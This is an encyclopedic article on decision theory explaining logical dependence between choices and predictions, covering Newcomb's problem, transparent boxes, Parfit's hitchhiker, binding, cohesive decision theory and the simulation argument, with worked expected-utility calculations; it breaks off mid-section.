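# Logical dependence between a decision and its predictors: Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, agent simulates predictor and the procrastination paradox

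## What it means for an outcome to depend on a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. In most everyday choices, nothing outside the agent depends on how it reasons until it acts. But sometimes another party has already predicted, simulated or copied the agent, so the same computation determines both the choice and some other part of the outcome. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In it, the contents of a closed box depend on an earlier prediction of whether the agent will take only that box or a second one as well. Philosophers and computer scientists have since devised harder cases of this kind, and rival theories of rational choice to deal with them. The theories are mostly alike in how they value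 outcomes, but they differ on what it means for an outcome to depend on a decision.

### Decision problems and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* starts with the example of a person deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Taking it and leaving it are the acts. Rain and sunshine are the states, which are conditions outside the walker's control. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as being dry but burdened with an umbrella.

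Since the walker doesn't know whether it will rain, the problem also needs probabilities. Decision theorists usually treat these as degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how confident the agent is. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* also calls them credences. An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before it gets a given piece of evidence or does a given calculation. Utility is a separate number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability if the agent performs that act.

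A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, applies this to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. A dull week of study has utility 1 if the student passes and −8 if the student fails. A week of fun has utility 5 if the student passes and −2 if the student fails. The student is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it.

- Study: 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1
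- Don't study: 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6

So the student should study, even though not studying dominates studying, which means that it does better in every state. Not studying is better both if the student passes (5 against 1) and if the student fails (−2 against −8). But dominance is a reliable guide only when the states do not depend on the act, and studying changes the chance of passing. Decision theorists disagree about what "depend" should mean in this condition.

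### The evidential and the causal rule

Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. It weights each outcome by the ordinary conditional probability of that outcome given the act, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Here EU is expected utility, U is utility, and Σ means a sum over all the possible outcomes. Under causal decision theory, the agent looks only at what the act would bring about:

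EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, a change that sets the act from outside. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates this with a model of smoking. One equation determines whether a person has a certain genetic lesion, another makes smoking depend partly on the lesion, and a third makes cancer depend on the lesion and perhaps on smoking. Computing do(smoke) means deleting the equation for smoking, writing "smokes" wherever smoking appears in the remaining equations, and working out the results. The lesion keeps its value because smoking does not appear in its equation. Conditioning on smoking instead keeps every equation and restricts the calculation to people who actually smoke, among whom the lesion is more common.

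Philosophers have stated the causal rule in several other ways. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett prefers Pearl's version largely on aesthetic grounds, because the prominent versions give the same values once the agent has described the causal situation correctly.

For the student, the evidential and causal rules give the same answer, provided that studying goes along with passing only because it helps. The rules give different answers when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. In the textbook chapter's example, smoking is harmless, and a gene produces both the desire to smoke and cancer. The utility is 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Under the evidential rule, smoking scores −7 and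 abstaining scores −2, so the agent abstains. Under the causal rule, the probability of cancer is a fixed number p whatever the agent does. Smoking then scores 1 − 10p and abstaining scores −10p, so the agent smokes.

Most people side with the causal rule in this example, because abstaining avoids evidence of the gene but doesn't change whether the agent has it. Defenders of the evidential rule reply that a realistic smoker already feels the desire to smoke, and that this desire already reveals the gene. Lighting the cigarette then adds no evidence, so the two credences become equal and the evidential rule also favours smoking. This defence works only to the extent that the gene acts through something the agent can notice.

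The causal rule is also odd, because it can rank acts sensibly while its expected utilities are poor forecasts of what will happen. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates this with a parasite that makes its hosts fonder of cats. An agent is 10% confident that it is infected, and would be 20% confident after petting a cat known to be uninfected. Being healthy has utility 100, being infected has utility 0, and petting the cat adds 1. The causal rule scores petting at 91 and not petting at 90, so the agent pets the cat, which seems right. But after petting it, the agent should expect a utility of 81.

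### Causal, statistical and logical links

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. The link between the display and the page is causal, because a different display would have led the scribe to write something different. The scribe's calculator and another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The link between their colors is only statistical, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green calculator.

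A merely statistical link need not be a coincidence. In the textbook's example, the gene explains why smoking and cancer go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simpler case, a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next one will too, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

Suppose two calculators in different rooms both work out 6288 + 1048, and each displays 7336. No signal passes between the rooms, and neither display causes the other. But if both calculators work properly, their answers must match, so anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other. This is logical dependence, a link between two events that holds because both are determined by the same computation or by logically related ones.

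Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the link between two calculators doesn't depend on an ordinary common cause, such as their shared history of engineers and factories, because a human calculator and an alien one on opposite sides of the universe would still display the same answer. An earlier essay, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, seems to me to give a sharper argument, using a case in which no history is missing. One calculator is on Mars and one on Venus, both are computing 123 × 456, and an observer knows the exact starting state of each. By the standard rules for causal graphs, an observer who knows all the causes should learn nothing about one display from the other. But if the observer hasn't done the multiplication, hearing that the Mars display reads 56,088 also tells them what the Venus display reads, because the only thing they lacked was the product.

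This sort of uncertainty, about facts that mathematics already settles, is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would never need to represent it, but agents with limited time do. The essay proposes adding the unknown product to the causal graph as a separate node, with both displays downstream of it. This also allows for faulty machines. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, the observer treats all three as evidence about the true product and concludes that the third is probably wrong.

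Logicians use a similar phrase in a stricter sense. In the textbook chapter's definition, two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. The displays are independent by that definition, since a cosmic ray could always corrupt one of them. Logical dependence as meant here comes from the computation behind the displays, and it is stronger the more faithfully each machine carries out that computation.

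### How a predictor can work

A predictor is anything that settles part of the outcome by working out what the agent will do. Many authors call it Omega. It might simulate the agent, prove something about it, or study it from outside.

A simulating predictor runs a copy of the agent in the situation the agent will face, so the agent's reasoning happens twice. If the agent is a deterministic program with known code and inputs, the predictor needs only enough computing power to run it. Simulating a person is far harder. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that near-perfect prediction of human choices would require an accurate simulation of a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any possible technology.

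Simulation can fail to finish when the agent is simulating too. Arbital describes a program for a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. The program simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. Against a copy of itself, it never finishes, because each simulation starts another. A revised program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies of this version do finish, and they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. A predictor that uses proofs can therefore reach a conclusion about a program without running it to the end.

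A predictor can study an agent from outside, without the agent's code or a copy of it. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories by their history and an examination, checks what earlier members of each category chose, and bases its prediction on that record. He thinks such a scheme could reach moderate accuracy with present-day means. The link between decision and prediction here looks more like the gene than the calculators, because a person who reconsiders and reaches a new conclusion stays in the same category. A psychologist with a detailed mental model of the agent falls in between, and the more closely the model follows the agent's actual reasoning, the more it resembles a simulation.

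An agent may also learn little about its own case from a predictor's good record with other people. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle, right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows what such students nearly always choose, so she can work out the prediction before she decides. Her choice therefore gives her no further evidence about it.

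Neal measures the strength of the link between act and prediction by the probability R that the prediction is correct, given the act that the agent takes. With two options, R = 1 is a perfect link and R = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. R can be below 1 because the predictor makes mistakes or because the agent acts partly by chance. Suppose half the agents take some act with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that always tells the two groups apart will still be right only 80% of the time.

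*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a formula that covers both sources of error. If the agent takes the act with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor forecasts that act with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). At α = 1 this is p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does. At α = 0.9, an agent that switches from never taking the act to always taking it raises the probability of that forecast from 0.1 to 0.9.

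### Acts and policies

An act is what the agent does in its current situation. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. If the walker will hear a forecast of either rain or sun before leaving, there are two acts but four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only on a forecast of rain, or take it only on a forecast of sun.

Picking the best act for each forecast usually also yields the best policy. The distinction between acts and policies matters when an outcome depends on what the agent would do after an observation that never comes. Suppose a friend leaves a warm coat at the end of the route, whatever the forecast, but only if she expects that the walker would take the umbrella on hearing "rain". On a day with a forecast of sun, whether the walker finds a coat depends on the part of his policy for rain, which he doesn't use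 that day.

Barnett argues that agents should evaluate their acts by way of policies, but also gives an example of how this can go wrong. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, and anyone who registered interest last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. The agent cannot remember whether it registered and has credence p that it did. Joining now has an expected value of 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50 dollars, so joining is worthwhile only if p is above one half. An agent that joined whatever the value of p, because joining is the last step of the best plan, would be ignoring the possibility that it never registered, which it can no longer change.

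### What varies and what stays fixed

The calculator example becomes a decision problem if the calculators are replaced with agents. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and a psychological twin who reason the same way and must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

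An agent following the causal rule holds the twin's choice fixed, finds that defecting pays $1,000 more in either case, and defects. The evidential rule scores cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000 if the twins are certain to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal decision theory argues that the agent should defect because cooperating is a sign of the twin's cooperation and not a cause of it. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to let the twin's choice vary with its own, as the evidential rule does, while holding the smoker's gene fixed, as the causal rule does.

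If the agent is a deterministic program, it has only one possible output in a given situation, so imagining it choosing differently is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. A logically impossible supposition of this kind is called a counterpossible, and there is no agreed account of what would follow from one. Yet the agent still has to compare its options, and to do that it must determine which facts may vary with its act and which must stay fixed.

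## Newcomb's problem with closed and open boxes, 1969 to 2010

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has filled a box or left it empty before an agent chooses, and the question is whether the agent may treat the box's contents as varying with its choice. William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the problem, and Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), this happened at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". So many philosophers took it up that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

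### The problem and the two calculations

One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the second box if it predicted one-boxing. It has left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing or a random choice, such as one made by tossing a coin. Most later versions let the agent see the $1,000, but Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's original. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy.

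Barnett quotes a more everyday version from the philosopher James Joyce, who took it from Howard Sobel. A rich psychologist stops someone on the way to the bank and offers them $1,000. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in their account if he expected them to refuse, and nothing if he expected them to accept. He has tried this on 200 people, half of whom took the cash, and was wrong about one of them.

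| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column. The argument for one-boxing uses conditional probabilities instead. Let R again be the probability of a correct prediction given the act, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility.

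- One-box: 1,000,000R
- Two-box: 1,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

One-boxing scores higher if 2,000,000R is more than 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005, so the predictor has to be only slightly better than a coin toss. With the psychologist's record, R is 0.995, and the scores are $995,000 for one-boxing and $6,000 for two-boxing. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), gives a condition that doesn't assume equal accuracy for both acts. One-boxing scores higher if the agent's credence that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

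Under the causal rule, the probability that the million is there is a fixed number p. One-boxing scores 1,000,000p and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing scores higher for every p. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested one way to get this result in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that their formula replaces the probability of an outcome given an act with the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do this, that would happen". The agent's choice has no effect on the earlier prediction, so the probability that the million would be there if the agent took one box equals the probability that it is there.

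Lewis traces the disagreement to two kinds of "if" statement. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which is very probably true, while two-boxers rely on "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand", which is also true.

Nozick noticed that the dominance argument depends on how the agent divides up the states. If the states are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", one-boxing does better in the first ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and worse in the second ($0 against $1,001,000), so neither act dominates. A two-boxer therefore needs a reason to prefer the original states. The causal theorist's reason is that the agent's choice can't affect what is already in the closed box, but can affect whether the prediction turns out right.

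The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Sobel in denying that one-boxing becomes clearly rational if the predictor is certain to be right. Some people think it does, because the only possible results are then $1,000,000 and $1,000. But a one-boxer who gets the million would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes, however reliable the predictor is. The same article reports Ellery Eells's version of the smoker's defence, on which even the evidential rule favours two-boxing. The agent's known beliefs and desires correspond to the smoker's desire, so its choice adds no evidence about the prediction. This defence fails if the predictor followed the agent's reasoning further than the agent has so far, as a simulating predictor would.

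According to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick favoured two-boxing but found that people "divide almost evenly" and that many think the other side is just being silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and both sides expect this in advance.

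Gibbard and Harper answered that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, and that the predictor in this problem does. Lewis gave the same answer: "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Two-boxers never had a chance to take a million, because the million was not in the box when they chose. Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) also defends this reply. On this view, the typical two-boxer chooses between $0 and $1,000 and takes the larger amount, while the typical one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller, so comparing their winnings doesn't show who chose better.

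Lewis concluded that one-boxers didn't have to accept the reply. He imagined a predictor that announces it will leave a million only for people who make the choice that is irrational by the evidential rule. Suppose that choice is one-boxing. An agent that believes the announcement is then nearly certain that it will find the million if it one-boxes and that it won't if it two-boxes. That makes one-boxing rational by the evidential rule, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the irrational choice is two-boxing leads to a similar contradiction. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. But then two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the acts don't tie. No predictor can therefore do to evidential theorists what Newcomb's predictor does to causal theorists, at least if the agent knows the rules when it chooses. Lewis called the result a standoff.

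The causal reply is consistent, but it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes this complaint and looks for a reply that would also trouble a one-boxer. One candidate, which Meacham takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, is a case in which evidential theorists end up poorer. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win the bet.

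A causal theorist ignores the predictor, because its announcements don't affect the game, and bets on the Yankees for an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 a game. An evidential theorist who hears "you will win" bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and one on the Yankees pays $1. An evidential theorist who hears "you will lose" also bets on the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. Over ten games, the causal theorist gains $7 on average and the evidential theorist loses $7.

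### When the boxes are open

Gibbard and Harper had already described a case in which followers of either theory get only $1,000. The predictor works as before, but both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Either way, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking one, so the causal rule favours two-boxing. The evidential rule does too, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about contents it can see. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. An agent that takes one box whatever it sees usually finds the million.

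Pruss (2025) thinks it "seems obvious" that the agent should take both boxes here, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. An evidential theorist can also try to explain why the agent who ends up poor in this case isn't irrational. In the dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, who saw an empty box, argues that Fred, who saw the million, is richer only because he had different evidence and so faced a different choice. With closed boxes, however, she had the same evidence as a two-boxer and did better.

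That defence compares agents at the moment of choice. Meacham applies the "why ain'cha rich?" argument earlier, before the agent sees the boxes. At that point, an evidential theorist expects committed one-boxers to end up richer, yet knows she will two-box anyway. Lewis's proof does not answer this objection, because it concerns only what an agent can expect when choosing.

### Four policies and two rules for the predictor

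With closed boxes, the predictor has only one situation to predict. With open boxes, the agent's choice can depend on whether it sees the million, which gives four possible policies. The rule "the predictor fills the box if it predicts one-boxing" then has two possible meanings.

Under what I will call the full-box rule, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing the million. Under the actual-situation rule, it fills the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box in the situation that actually arises. The table shows what each policy earns.

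| Policy | Full-box rule, no errors | Full-box rule, 1% errors (average) | Actual-situation rule, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only on seeing the million | $1,000,000 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only on seeing an empty box | $0 | $10,010 | No consistent outcome |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

Under the full-box rule each policy has exactly one outcome, because the predictor has a single question to answer. It must answer that question even if it then leaves the box empty and the agent never sees a million. (Some writers conclude that an agent looking at a million should wonder whether it is the predictor's simulation.)

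The actual-situation rule works differently because the contents of the box help determine the act that the predictor is trying to predict. An agent that one-boxes only on seeing the million will one-box if the predictor fills the box and two-box if the predictor leaves it empty. The prediction is right in both cases, and the rule doesn't determine which one occurs. An agent that one-boxes only on seeing an empty box makes the prediction wrong in both cases, because it two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* concludes that no predictor can follow this rule for every possible agent.

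Meacham deals with both difficulties by stipulation. Agents that would make a correct prediction impossible are not allowed to play, and if both outcomes are possible, the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. The second stipulation changes which policy is best. Under the full-box rule, an agent can get the million and still plan to take the $1,000 if the box is empty. With Meacham's stingy predictor, that plan earns $1,000, and only an agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing an empty box gets the million.

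In the full-box case, a small error rate breaks the tie between the two best policies. If the predictor is wrong with probability e, always one-boxing earns $1,000,000(1 − e) on average. One-boxing only on seeing the million earns $1,000e more, because the agent collects the $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. A small error rate also makes it possible to apply the evidential rule. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees the million is certain to one-box, so calculating the probability of any outcome given that it two-boxes involves dividing by zero. If errors are possible, these probabilities are defined, and the rule favours two-boxing by $1,000.

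Adding an error rate doesn't fix the actual-situation rule, though. The predictor cannot be wrong 1% of the time about an agent that one-boxes only when it sees the million, because that agent makes every prediction come true. The predictor also cannot be right 99% of the time about an agent that always does the opposite of the prediction. For these agents, someone has to specify how the predictor fills the box, because "99% accurate" doesn't determine it.

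Open boxes also reveal part of what the predictor knows. Arbital gives the example of an agent that has until the end of the day to choose and resolves to one-box only if the S&P 500 rises that day. If the agent then sees the million, it learns that the index will probably rise, and it can borrow money to buy options. According to the page, such a forecast could easily be worth more than the million.

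### Wanting to have been committed

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure without the boxes. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert. A driver skilled at reading faces will take him to town if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying would bring him nothing, so he would refuse. The driver sees this in his face and leaves him in the desert. The evidential rule doesn't help him, because paying gives him no further good news once he is safe.

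Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right with probability r. His expected value is r × $999,000 if he is someone who would pay and (1 − r) × $1,000,000 if he is someone who would refuse, so being a payer is better if r is above about 0.50025. The arithmetic is the same as for open boxes under the full-box rule, if we compare always two-boxing with one-boxing only on seeing the million and subtract $1,000 from every outcome. Being rescued corresponds to seeing the million, and paying corresponds to leaving the thousand behind.

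In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks the intention, and the money arrives in the morning, before it is time to drink. Nobody has to drink to keep the money, so by the afternoon there will be no reason to drink. It is hard to see how a person who knows this can sincerely intend to drink. Kavka's subject may therefore be unable even to form the plan, whereas the hitchhiker's difficulty is that he won't pay.

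The philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people can form such plans and carry them out. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, sets out the argument in order to attack it. Gauthier argues that others will exclude people from useful agreements if they would break a promise whenever they benefited from doing so. Pretending to be trustworthy won't solve this, because people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so it is in their interest to be trustworthy. He also claims that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. Keeping the promise is therefore rational, even when breaking it would benefit the agent more.

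Parfit accepts that the disposition is useful and rejects the last step. In his main example, two people are stuck on an island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The victim sensibly makes himself into someone who ignores threats, since the bomber can see that threats have become pointless. Then the bomber has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. Under Gauthier's first version of the principle, it is rational for the victim to refuse and die, and Gauthier accepted this at one point. Later he held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit replied by adding to the example that the disposition had once saved the victim's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On balance the disposition has still been good for the victim,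 so under the revised principle he should still refuse and die.

In another of Parfit's examples, a robber wants a man to open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that the robber will see that threats are useless. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does him no good, since the robber has already seen him take the drug.

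These examples are strong evidence against the general principle that a useful disposition makes every act it produces rational. They are weaker evidence about the hitchhiker who pays, because in that case the disposition worked. The bomber's disposition has failed, like that of a committed one-boxer who is looking at an empty box.

Gauthier also argued that the ordinary self-interest theory supports his own theory, since people do better if they believe his. Parfit gives a reply that he credits to Shelly Kagan. The two theories contradict each other, so Gauthier's is false if the ordinary theory is true, and if the ordinary theory is false, its support is no reason to accept Gauthier's.

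Causal theorists can take Parfit's position on Newcomb's problem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article explains that they can agree that a rational person who expects the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when she faces the boxes. Schwarz questions whether she should cultivate the disposition, using a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the ordinary problem, but a demon has left the opaque one empty if she worked out that the agent would one-box in the ordinary problem. So whether it pays to be a one-boxer depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet.

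### Binding oneself

Perhaps the theories are not to blame if the trouble comes from being unable to commit. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) defends the causal rule in this way. In its example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that the offers end in a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve does better to take each piece, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and is expelled. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion subtracts 10, so she ends up at −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her at 0.

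If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Without that ability, she always has reason to take the next piece, and the paper accepts that she is rationally required to get herself expelled. It attributes her suffering to her inability to bind herself, not to irrational choices. To make this easier to accept, the paper replaces Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking their piece.

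The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* supports the same view with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The visible box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25. The agent trusts the predictor, so it will bet on "accurate". Knowing this in advance, it can reasonably one-box and expect $125. But two-boxing and betting on "inaccurate" pays $50 more than that combination whatever the prediction was ($175 instead of $125 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and −$25 instead of −$75 if it expected two-boxing). The post replies that the agent cannot choose a whole plan. It controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person.

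Meacham considers a general version of this defence, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under it, a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle favours the evidential theory. An evidential theorist who can bind herself will commit to one-boxing before she sees the open boxes, and will bet on the Yankees before the predictor speaks, so neither case counts against her theory. But if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, a causal theorist who can bind himself gains nothing by doing so, because he cannot affect the prediction, and he two-boxes and stays poor.

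The post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a way for an agent to commit itself to one-boxing. Before seeing the boxes, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it one-boxes. Two-boxing then gains $1,000 and forfeits $1,001, so one-boxing is better by a dollar, whether or not the million is there. The post describes difficulty in getting an evidential agent to make the deposit. But an agent that foresees its own later choices has good reason to make it, since it expects about $1,000,000 with the deposit and $1,000 without it.

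Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. A problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, he argues, and doing well in it doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. It would be nice to be omniscient too, but we still count it against a theory if it gives bad advice to people who are not. The principle would be more plausible if every theory did badly without binding, since nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible. To show that this isn't so, Meacham constructs a theory that does well. He calls it cohesive decision theory, and it tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. It scores whole policies:

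CoEU(policy) = Σ ic(w : policy) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : policy) is its initial credence in w, supposing it follows the policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and performs the act that this policy assigns to its present situation. A policy can assign different acts to different observations, but the agent's observations don't affect the policy's score. Updateless decision theory, which dates from 2009, also chooses policies on the basis of the prior.

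The supposition can be evidential or causal, as in the older theories. In the evidential version, with open boxes and Meacham's stingy predictor, always one-boxing scores nearly $1,000,000 and the other permitted policies score about $1,000. So the agent one-boxes, even if it sees that the box is empty because the predictor made a rare mistake. Meacham admits that this is counterintuitive. He also describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes in. Her best policy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go to the bar. This is the same fault as in the gym example, where the agent acts on one part of a good plan without being able to count on the rest.

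Some people asked Meacham why an agent should care about its initial credences when it has better ones now. He replied that the objection assumes the standard theory, because the two theories disagree about what is reasonable given an agent's current credences. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open which credences count as initial. The first ones the agent ever had seem an arbitrary choice, and Meacham prefers the ones it ought to have with no evidence. The choice affects the theory's advice. If the initial credences already take into account what is in the boxes, every policy of one-boxing looks $1,000 worse than two-boxing, so an agent that follows the theory two-boxes.

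## The argument that you may be the predictor's simulation, from 2005

Meacham's cohesive theory gets the million by scoring whole policies. Another argument keeps the causal rule of scoring single acts but questions what the agent should believe about where it is. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the agent may be that copy. The copy chooses before the predictor fills the box, and its choice helps cause what the predictor puts there, so a causal theorist has an ordinary reason to one-box.

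Several people thought of this independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis proposed it a month later. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) also contains a version, with a note that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier. Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. But Neal points out that in such passages the writers show no awareness that the person choosing might be the replica.

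Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, also from 2006, supports one-boxing on different grounds. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) groups Drescher's view with theories in which a single decision governs both the agent's act and the prediction. In the simulation argument, the agent affects only one of these, depending on whether it is in the simulation or the real world.

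### Why prediction might require a copy

Aaronson imagines someone in front of the boxes who remembers being caught with candy bars at summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, the predictor has to know what the person would remember and what they would do with the memory. People can let the choice depend on any memory or feeling, so a predictor that is reliable about the boxes could predict everything else about them. Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete". He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so the predictor's model is another you by definition.

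A commenter on the post, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor only has to predict which boxes a person takes, which might require simulating only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the choice could depend on any other part, for example if the person decided by counting letters, but most people won't decide that way. Wolfgang's better objection was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. An agent that finds the argument convincing is therefore easy to predict without a copy, so the argument no longer applies to it.

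Neal argues instead from the predictor's accuracy. A person's choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation, so he thinks only a detailed simulation could be right nearly every time. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a process with the right structure is conscious whatever it is made of, which implies that the simulated person has experiences just like the real person's. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a physical system, and nobody knows whether an imperfect copy of a brain would usually make the same choice.

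### The calculation

Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 in being the copy, and that both versions care only about the money the real person takes home. If the agent is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. By the causal rule, the advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

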